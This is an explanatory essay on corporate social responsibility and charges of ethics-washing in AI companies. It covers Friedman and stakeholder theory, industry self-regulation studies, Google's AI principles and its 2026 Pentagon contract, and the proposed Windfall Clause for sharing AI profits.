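# Corporate social responsibility and charges of ethics-washing in AI labs

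## Friedman's shareholder view and stakeholder theory

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for society beyond what the law requires, whatever its motive. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies practise it by publishing ethics principles, promising to share future profits and pledging to hold back models that prove dangerous. Critics doubt much of this. They call it ethics-washing when a company uses the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible or avoid regulation without accepting real constraint, and safety-washing when a company uses claims and commitments about AI safety in the same way.

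Both charges depend on the premise that real constraint would be better, and so that a company acts well when it gives up profit for the public good. Business ethicists have argued over that premise for half a century. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case against it, and he also explained why companies would fake responsibility.

### Friedman's argument

In *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for *The New York Times*, Friedman (1970) argues that only people can have responsibilities, so anyone who assigns them to business must say which people owe what to whom. In Friedman's view, a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run it as they want. That generally means making as much money as possible within "the basic rules of the society", which include both law and ethical custom. The executive may be as generous as he likes with his own money and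 time, and his conscience may lead him to refuse to work for certain corporations, but in his job he acts as the owners' agent.

Friedman reasons that if an executive's "social responsibility" means anything, it must mean acting against the owners' interest. His examples are an executive who holds prices down to fight inflation, one who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's interest requires, and one who hires the long-term unemployed over better qualified applicants to reduce poverty. Each spends stockholders' money if returns fall, customers' money if prices rise, and employees' money if wages drop. Friedman calls this a tax. The executive decides whom to tax, how heavily, and where the proceeds go, although nobody elected him and the owners hired him to serve them. Friedman also rejects the argument that pollution and poverty are too urgent to wait for politics. He says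 the people who make it have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and now want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get by vote.

Friedman also doubts that an executive can pursue social goals effectively, or for long. Knowing how to run a company doesn't make him an expert on inflation. If he holds his price down to fight it, customers may spend the difference elsewhere, or he may produce less and cause a shortage. Stockholders can also fire him, and customers and employees can leave for less scrupulous rivals.

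Summaries of Friedman's argument often omit its limits. His closing formula allows a business to pursue profit only in "open and free competition without deception or fraud". He also makes an exception for corporations that people establish for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a school, whose managers should aim at the service rather than money. An individual proprietor may likewise give up profit, since the money is his own. Friedman's objection is therefore to spending without the owners' consent, and it has little force where the owners agreed to another purpose from the start. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales extend this reasoning. Schechter's *Where Friedman Was Wrong* reports their view that a company should maximise its shareholders' welfare, which can differ from the market value of their shares.

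In a less familiar passage, Friedman discusses CSR that costs the owners nothing. He writes that in practice the doctrine is often "a cloak for actions that are justified on other grounds". A large employer in a small town may pay for local amenities because they attract good employees, lower the wage bill or reduce theft and sabotage. Advocates of AI pledges would later cite the recruiting benefit as a reason to make them. The employer also earns goodwill by calling the expense social responsibility. Friedman calls this "hypocritical window dressing" but says he cannot summon much indignation at it. Asking executives to stop for the sake of a free society, he argues, would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. He does admire owners who disdain such tactics "as approaching fraud".

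Friedman objected more to CSR pledges that cost a company money than to those that pay for themselves, while critics of ethics-washing prefer the costly ones. He considered a costly pledge an illegitimate tax, and one that pays for itself ordinary business with a misleading label. Critics fear that talk of responsibility keeps regulators away, whereas Friedman thought it would bring them in by strengthening the belief that profit is wicked and needs outside control.

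### Stakeholder theory

The main rival to the shareholder view dates from 1984, when the philosopher R. Edward Freeman published *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*. In EVERFI's *Looking Beyond Shareholders*, Freeman recalls thinking it was common sense for a company to worry about any group that it could affect or that could affect it. Stakeholder theory makes this a duty, holding that managers should weigh the interests of employees, customers, suppliers and communities along with those of shareholders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* locates the disagreement in how to use residual revenue, the money left after the company has met its contracts. Employees get their wages on either view, but the shareholder view would use the remainder to enrich shareholders, while stakeholder theory would use it to benefit everyone with a stake.

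Freeman's 1984 defence of stakeholder theory was partly strategic. He argued that a company does better when it balances its stakeholders' interests. This hardly contradicts Friedman, who did not object to kindness that increases profits. Other writers dispute the premises of the agency argument. They say that shareholders own stock, a type of security, rather than the firm itself, and that managers never promise to run the firm for shareholders alone.

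Harms to people outside a trade are a more serious problem for Friedman. His ideal market rests on consent, since every party to a trade gains by it or stays out. But a family living downwind of a factory is not a party to the factory's trades. If the law doesn't tax or restrict the smoke, the company can obey every rule and still profit at the family's expense. Friedman would send the family to the legislature, because he saw taxing and restricting such harms as the government's work. This answer depends on the legislature being independent of the factory, and Friedman himself had little faith in that. *The Intellectual History of Milton Friedman's Criticism of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Smith, 2024) traces his lifelong suspicion that businesses use political influence to win privileges and suppress competition. Late in life he remarked that it is in the business community's self-interest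 "to get government on its side". Where companies have helped to write the rules, obeying them is a weak limit on corporate conduct, and an executive is not overruling the voters when he declines to exploit a gap that his own lobbyists kept open.

This does not mean the executive can be trusted to serve all stakeholders. Stakeholder theorists have not said clearly who counts as a stakeholder (creditors, the government and even competitors have some stake in a firm) or what it means to balance one group against another. A manager who serves several groups, with no common measure for weighing their interests, can justify almost any decision as good for one of them. He can defend raising his own pay as a way to retain talent, closing a plant as a way to protect customers from higher prices, and a bad year for profit as a good year for the community. Defenders of the shareholder view conclude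 that making managers accountable to everyone leaves them effectively unaccountable.

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, the Harvard law scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) argue that stakeholder governance could harm the stakeholders it is meant to help. If shareholders lose control over managers and no other group gains it, managers have more freedom but no new reason to use it for the benefit of workers or neighbours. The hope that companies will reform themselves also delays laws that would protect the public. This argument is close to the charge of ethics-washing but doesn't require bad faith, because even a sincere manager's promise can delay legislation.

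### The Business Roundtable statement

In 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of major American companies, stated that the paramount duty of boards was to stockholders. In August 2019 it issued a new Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, in which 181 chief executives promised to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well. Newspapers greeted the statement as a turning point, and it gave researchers an unusually good chance to test whether companies keep such promises.

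In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) tested whether the statement was a commitment or public relations meant to improve the signatories' image and deflect regulation. A commitment should have begun to show in the signatories' official documents, while public relations should have left those documents unchanged. They collected more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies among the signatories and followed the companies for two years.

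They looked first at governance guidelines, in which boards state whom the directors serve. Of the 128 companies, 105 updated their guidelines in the period. Nine changed the language on corporate purpose, and 57 kept wording that recognised a duty only to shareholders. Apple revised its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders. In the whole sample, only seven companies had guidelines that put stakeholders on a roughly equal footing with shareholders, and at least two of those, Cummins and International Paper, had used such language before 2019.

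Shareholders then submitted 42 proposals to 26 signatories, with requests such as reviewing the company's governance in light of the statement, adding employees as directors, or converting the company into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose). All 26 companies resisted. Some asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to let them keep a proposal off the ballot, and when a proposal reached a vote, the board recommended voting against it. Seventeen companies said that they already followed the statement's principles and planned no major changes. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase had chaired the Roundtable when it issued the statement, but the company's lawyers told the regulator that the statement "does not subject the Company to any new commitments". Companies paid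 much of directors' compensation in stock, and Bebchuk and Tallarita found no case in which a company tied directors' pay to a stakeholder goal.

Martin Lipton, a prominent corporate lawyer who defends stakeholder governance, and his colleague William Savitt answered an early version of the paper in *More Myths from Lucian Bebchuk*, calling its method "a farce". They argued that existing corporate law already lets directors serve all stakeholders, so boards had no reason to rewrite their guidelines, and the guidelines were the wrong place to look for evidence. They pointed instead to what companies had done: JPMorgan Chase had committed billions to minority communities, General Motors had a majority-female board, and scores of large companies had agreed to measure themselves against standard stakeholder metrics.

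They are right that governance documents cannot show how a company treats its workers. But their examples cannot show the statement's effect either, because they do not compare any signatory with a company that did not sign, or with its own record before 2019. The companies' replies to their shareholders are harder to dismiss. A firm that says it was already doing everything in a pledge may be telling the truth, but in that case the pledge did not commit it to anything further.

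### Responsible Care

Pollution is better documented than corporate purpose, and the American chemical industry ran a voluntary programme long enough for economists to measure the result. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, created the programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which included more than 100 management practices.

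The codes prescribed activities but left the results to each company. King and Lenox note in their 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, that a firm could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

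Andrew King and Michael Lenox wanted to know whether such a programme could work. Companies might shame laggards in private meetings, absorb new norms and share good methods. But dirty companies might join to avoid scrutiny, and members might make less effort once they were protected from it. King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions, to assemble data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They computed each plant's emissions as E = Σ w × e, where e is the number of pounds of a chemical released and w is its toxicity weight, the inverse of the quantity that triggers emergency action after a spill. A pound of arsenic, with a threshold of one pound, therefore counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then subtracted the emissions expected of a plant of that size in that sector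 and year from E, so a positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than its peers.

Members were dirtier than other firms in their sectors, and more of them worked in dirty sectors. They also improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference loses statistical significance when the model compares each firm with itself over time, a comparison that relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. King and Lenox therefore conclude only that members improved no faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have pointed to real progress that membership did not cause. Lenox later attributed the decline to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

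A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for firms choosing whether to join, using among other things their membership of the trade association before the programme existed. It estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants, at a time when pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year. The programme did better on accidents, preventing an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants a year over the same period, depending on the method. One possible reason is that a company bears heavy losses from an explosion at its own plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

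King and Lenox suspected that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program needed punishment by informed outsiders to work. They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry moved partway toward outside enforcement. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system, and from 2005 it required members to get third-party certification.

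*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member and non-member plants among 821 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. An auditor can only check a company against the standard, and if the standard requires only procedures, a plant can pass without reducing its emissions. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial evaluation among the conditions that make self-regulation work, along with pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation, which an auditor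 does not supply.

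## Google's AI ethics programme and the charge of ethics-washing

King's conditions for self-regulation include the threat of government regulation, and critics of technology companies argue that ethics programmes weaken that threat. Wagner (2018) made this argument early, in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. He held that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology had turned to ethics as the easy option, and that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". The paper's full title includes the term ethics-washing, which Wagner credited in a footnote to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a Cambridge conference in May 2018.

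Wagner's example is DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. At a conference, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. But DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that. She had some reason to blame others, since the UK's data regulator had ruled against the hospital trust that shared the records, not against DeepMind. Wagner objects that a company could present itself as ethical while avoiding responsibility for a breach of the law.

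Wagner saw the same confusion in the European Commission's plan to base voluntary AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law. He asked why the Commission did not simply call for the Charter's enforcement. People cannot sue over rights that appear only in a voluntary guideline. The Commission had threatened stricter regulation without specifying when it would act, so the guidelines might not become binding until companies had violated them often and publicly.

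Wagner does not reject ethics, and he offers six minimum criteria for telling a serious ("thick") commitment from a "thin" one:

1. All relevant stakeholders take part early and regularly.
2. An external and independent body can exercise oversight.
3. The organisation is open about how and why it makes its decisions.
4. Its list of standards is stable and not arbitrary, and it can plausibly justify choosing some values over others.
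5. Ethics does not substitute for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. The organisation states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

### The EU's missing red lines

The Commission's guidelines came out in April 2019, and one of the 52 experts who wrote them publicly complained about the process. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines". The final text used neither that term nor "non-negotiable".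 It referred to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, and lobbying associations brought the industry's share to half. Only four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, supported Metzinger's account and named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as a leading opponent of the red lines. Industry was not behind every deletion. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over a passage on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness, and the group reduced it to a footnote.

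Metzinger used the term "ethics-washing" for debates that companies cultivate to postpone or prevent legislation. In slides for a European Parliament panel, Metzinger (2019) called the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on some of the draft text, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019). Yet Metzinger also wrote that the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject, in an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

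There is some evidence that work on the guidelines delayed legislation. The expert group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it broke off that discussion in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. The EU still passed its AI Act in 2024, which bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Versions of three of Metzinger's four red lines became law within about five years. The Act exempts military uses, so it left autonomous weapons to companies' own promises.

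Metzinger also accused technology companies of funding academic ethics research to create an illusion of action, as Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared such funding with the tobacco industry's and found that 58 per cent of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. The main objection is that a grant does not show that its recipient changed a conclusion, and much of the money pays for technical work with no bearing on regulation. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, Mohamed Abdalla sees the problem as the "overinflation" of one view in academia and policymaking, which could happen even if every researcher were honest. The Partnership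 on AI, which Google, DeepMind and other companies founded in 2016 to work with civil society, attracted similar suspicion. The digital rights group Access Now, which itself takes some money from technology companies, left in October 2020, having concluded that the partnership had not changed its corporate members' attitudes.

### From Project Maven to the dismissals

Google's ethics programme grew out of a staff protest in 2018, when several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google supplied AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They set out seven general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed applications that Google would not pursue. Kelleher (2018) noted in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial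 Intelligence* that Google promised to refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. The word "overall" left Google to judge whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms, and Pichai added that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The principles seem to have had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with its AI principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications and might have lost anyway. Keeping engineers happy was also good business, and Friedman would have considered it window dressing to call that a principle.

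In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight members to advise it on applying the principles. The members included Floridi, from the EU group, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions. The council would have met only a few times a year and could not have stopped a project, so its loss may have mattered less than the publicity suggested.

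Google also employed critics of its own technology. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the energy use and biased training data of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including identifying the people who had reviewed the paper, and Google ended her employment immediately.

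Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the company had accepted her resignation. In his account, the team had submitted the paper a day before its deadline and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Other Google researchers objected that reviewers normally checked papers for confidential material, not for the quality of the literature review.

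Mitchell then searched her work email for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru, and Google dismissed her in February 2021. The company accused her of moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data outside its systems. Mitchell said she was trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal. Google may have had a valid complaint about data security and also been glad to lose a critic. Whichever account of Gebru's departure is right, managers could block a paper on the risks of a technology the company was about to sell, and her team had no independent body to appeal to.

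### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google rewrote its principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. The list had covered weapons and certain kinds of surveillance (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025). Google's spokesperson referred reporters to a blog post by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, but Fortune (2025) found no mention of the old promises in the post. Hassabis and Manyika did not argue that the 2018 pledge was a mistake because democracies need AI for their defence, though a person could sincerely hold that view.

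The change had practical consequences in 2026. In February the Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic, a rival developer, as a supply chain risk unless it dropped contract terms against lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to stop Google from accepting similar demands. Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that about 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, and that he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal containing contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, who, by Turner's account, had not acted on it by the time Google signed the deal. Around 600 Google employees opposed the deal, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.

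Google announced the contract in April, and on 1 May the Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting, describes some of the terms: the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. This wording allows both uses if someone judges the oversight appropriate.

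In 2018, Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed a separate pledge not to take part in or support developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis has maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to turntrout's *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a shorter version of the essay published under Turner's pen name. Dean left Google in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), though Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure with the contract.

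Others gave explicit reasons for leaving. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in protest in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, followed in October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts her objection to current work for the American and Israeli militaries with the fears of AI researchers who quit because the technology might turn against humanity. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have "no right to control or veto" the Pentagon's use of its AI. A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews every such contract for compliance with its AI principles, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

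Staff at DeepMind's London office have since turned to labour law. On 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED report, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account, describes the vote as imminent. It also reports management's legal position that a union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts staff work on. The company is also looking to amend a clause that barred employees for life from disparaging it, after Liguori made it public.

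Staff pressure helped to end a contract in 2018 but failed to prevent another in 2026. Refusal had become riskier, because the Pentagon was punishing a company that refused while rivals were signing. Staff may also have become easier to replace. One current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who left, although the organisers Steinhorn interviewed think the researchers still have a great deal of leverage.

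### Google against Wagner's criteria

Google's programme does badly on most of the six criteria. Its council of outsiders lasted nine days and would only have advised. Nobody independent of Google can overrule its judgement that a contract complies with the principles, and outsiders cannot check that judgement for classified work. The standards were not stable. Google dropped the exclusions after less than seven years and justified the new text without explaining why it had abandoned those promises. In its annual report on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes the principles as "updated last year" to reflect its latest understanding of the technology's opportunities and risks.

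The programme does better on human rights. The current principles still refer to international law and human rights, so on paper Google doesn't substitute ethics for them. The Pentagon contract reveals more than the principles do about conflicts with the law. A customer entitled to every lawful use has little reason to care about a supplier's ethical objections to those uses. Turner pointed out to colleagues that mass surveillance with AI can be lawful because legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind.

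Wagner's criteria concern procedure, and Responsible Care showed that a company can follow procedures without improving results. A company can also improve results without such procedures, as Google did in 2018 when it gave up Maven despite having hardly any of Wagner's safeguards. Google's principles are therefore hard to call purely cosmetic in that period, but they depended on the staff's ability to enforce them and on managers' willingness to keep them. In Transformer, Turner quotes Hassabis as telling his biographer that he had first hoped to secure safety at DeepMind in a "trustless" way, meaning one that did not rely on anyone's good faith, and had later put his energy into building trust instead.

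### Whether a code changes decisions

Better oversight would still achieve little if engineers ignored the principles in their daily work. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a written code affects decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, on matters such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, and were told to consider it, while a control group did not see it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, for either students or professionals.

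van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, cites the experiment at second hand as showing a "complete lack of effect", which is too strong. A sample of this size can miss a small effect, and the participants chose between hypothetical options with no manager or deadline to worry about. They also read a professional association's code, which no employer was enforcing. The result counts against the idea that reading good principles makes people act on them, but it leaves open what a company could achieve by attaching principles to reviews and promotions.

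In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study without a control group, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that product launches took priority over the workers' concerns, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Workers who raised problems did so at considerable personal risk.

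### Bietti's defence of ethics

Findings like these can make ethics itself look useless. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls that conclusion "ethics bashing" and argues that it shares a mistake with ethics-washing, because both reduce moral philosophy to its corporate uses. A company that sets up an ethics board to improve its image treats ethics as an instrument, and a critic who dismisses ethics because of the board accepts the company's definition of ethics as boards, codes and self-governance schemes.

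Bietti finds three misunderstandings behind ethics bashing. Critics mistake philosophy for a communications strategy that covers up bad behaviour. They assume people must choose between philosophy and political representation and organising. And they dismiss philosophy as ivory-tower theorising about problems that need practical solutions. Bietti sees ethics as a mode of inquiry that is valuable in itself as a way of seeking knowledge. It lets people question any practice, including self-regulation, and compare it with other policies in its legal, political and economic setting.

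The Google case gives her some support. Turner and Liguori used moral arguments against the Pentagon contract, and the union's organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. The charge of ethics-washing is itself a moral claim, since anyone who makes it must believe that deceiving the public or escaping regulation is wrong and be able to explain why. A critic who gave up moral reasoning because companies had abused it would have no grounds for objecting to the abuse.

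Bietti nonetheless accepts the critics' claims that ethics-washing is real and growing, and that people have misused the language of ethics to support deregulation and self-regulation. She also denies that moral philosophy requires any particular scheme of self-regulation or governance, so a company cannot cite the value of ethics to defend its ethics board.

Her argument therefore defends moral philosophy but leaves company ethics work to be judged case by case. She values the kind of inquiry in Gebru's paper, but gives no reason to think that an employer will tolerate it when it threatens a product. Van Maanen agrees that critics should not confuse a company's use of ethics with ethics as such, but he finds it unclear what ethics would contribute to the fight against ethics-washing. Companies are more involved in writing guidelines than in enforcing them, and he holds that academics who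 write lists of principles are partly responsible for how companies use them.

Van Maanen argues that ethicists should start from particular cases and study the politics around them. He draws on Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who sat on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members usually agreed about what to do in a specific case and disagreed only when they turned to general principles. Similarly, Google's staff organised most effectively against a single contract, which was for analysing drone footage. The principles Google wrote in response were general enough that, after the company removed its weapons pledge, Hassabis could still claim they had not changed.

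## The Windfall Clause as corporate social responsibility

Google could abandon its weapons pledge because nobody outside the company had a right to enforce it. A Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company binds itself to donate part of any extremely large future profits, and it would give an outsider the right to enforce that promise. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They acknowledge that critics dismiss many corporate AI principles as ethics-washing, and they present the clause as a commitment concrete enough to answer that charge.

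*The Windfall Clause* raises the concern that AI could replace most human labour and leave much of the world's income with the shareholders of a few firms. Governments could tax those firms, but the money would go mostly to citizens of the countries that host them, whereas a contract could send it anywhere. OpenAI helped fund the report, which cites the company's own limit on investors' profits as a precedent, and the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, worked there by the time it came out. These ties are a good reason to check the report's assumptions.

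### The formula

A signatory's yearly payment would depend on its pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly economic output of the world. A fixed dollar threshold would lose its meaning if AI made the economy grow very quickly. O’Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets as an illustration, not a final proposal:

| Profits as a share of GWP | Share owed on profits within the bracket |
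|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. A company whose profits equal 2 per cent of GWP owes nothing on the first 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent of the next 0.9, and 20 per cent of the remaining 1:

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209

It therefore owes 0.209 per cent of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits.

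Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, is the only company that would have owed anything under the clause in 2018. It made about $111 billion, or 0.129 per cent of gross world product, and would have paid roughly $250 million. The 1 per cent bracket is there so that a company starts paying long before the sums become painful. Early payments would test the system and give a court evidence that the company meant to be bound. The money would go to a separate body, the other party to the contract. In one design, this body is a trust with everyone in the world as an equal beneficiary.

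### What the company would gain

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill, recruit more easily and face less political risk. Friedman had already described the pursuit of goodwill and cheaper recruitment as self-interest under a "cloak" of responsibility.

The Windfall Clause's promise of lower political risk fits awkwardly with its use as an answer to charges of ethics-washing. O'Keefe and colleagues think governments would be less inclined to tax a signatory excessively, regulate it harshly or seize its assets. They cite the precedent of Union Minière, a Belgian mining company that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size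 of the profits.

Critics of ethics-washing fear that a company could sign the Windfall Clause to discourage taxation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they support public solutions, that a private contract cannot stop a state from taxing, and that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause. But a company that signs for that reason has no reason to agree with them.

On recruitment, *The Windfall Clause* cites a finding that firms with a strong reputation for CSR pay 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. The figure is from Nyborg and Zhang's *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (2011), which was published in a journal in 2013. Nyborg and Zhang matched Norwegian wage records for about 109,000 full-time employees with surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents named up to five employers they would most like to work for and ticked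 the qualities they associated with each. A firm's CSR score was the share of respondents naming it who ticked "corporate social responsibility". Nyborg and Zhang then estimated how the logarithm of yearly wages varied with this score, adjusting for age, education, sex, family status and region.

The coefficient was −0.38, comparing a firm that all its admirers associate with CSR with a firm that none of them do. No two firms in the data were that far apart, since scores ran from 0 to 0.88. Because the model uses logarithms, the coefficient means a difference of about 32 per cent rather than 38. When Nyborg and Zhang adjusted for industry, and then for other qualities of the employer, the coefficient for men shrank to between −0.18 and −0.24. For women it was close to zero in most of these versions of the model.

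This design does not support a causal reading, because Nyborg and Zhang compared different firms in a single year and could not see whether wages fell when a firm's reputation improved. Responsible firms may also have different jobs to fill. The score measures reputation rather than conduct, and it covers only employers popular enough to be listed. Nyborg and Zhang add in a footnote that a preliminary analysis of the young professionals' own reported wages showed no clear relationship with CSR. That sample was much smaller, but its members were all highly educated and so resemble AI researchers more than the average Norwegian employee does.

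Experiments are better suited to the causal question. Hedblom, Hickman and List, in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real firm and found that advertising its CSR raised the number of applicants by 25 per cent. In an experimental game between firms and workers, Slonim (2021), in *Who Benefits from Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that wages remained the most effective way to attract and motivate people, and that donations mattered less than earlier work had suggested. Firms in the game also offset their donations by offering lower wages. A pledge may well help a lab to recruit, but none of these studies measured how much machine-learning researchers value a promise of distant and unlikely donations.

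### The Delaware argument

More major American corporations are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state. Delaware law allows corporations to give to charity, but their directors must still act in the corporation's interest. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors' decisions that are informed, disinterested and made in good faith. A director can defend a gift by pointing to the goodwill it brings.

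Delaware courts also require gifts to be reasonable. Their guide is the limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10 per cent of taxable income, and they have applied it leniently. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, shareholders objected to a company's gift to an art museum that bore a director's name. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7 per cent of net income or more than 15, and the court found it reasonable without deciding which figure was right. However, the court was approving a settlement, so the case is weak support for a far larger promise such as the Windfall Clause.

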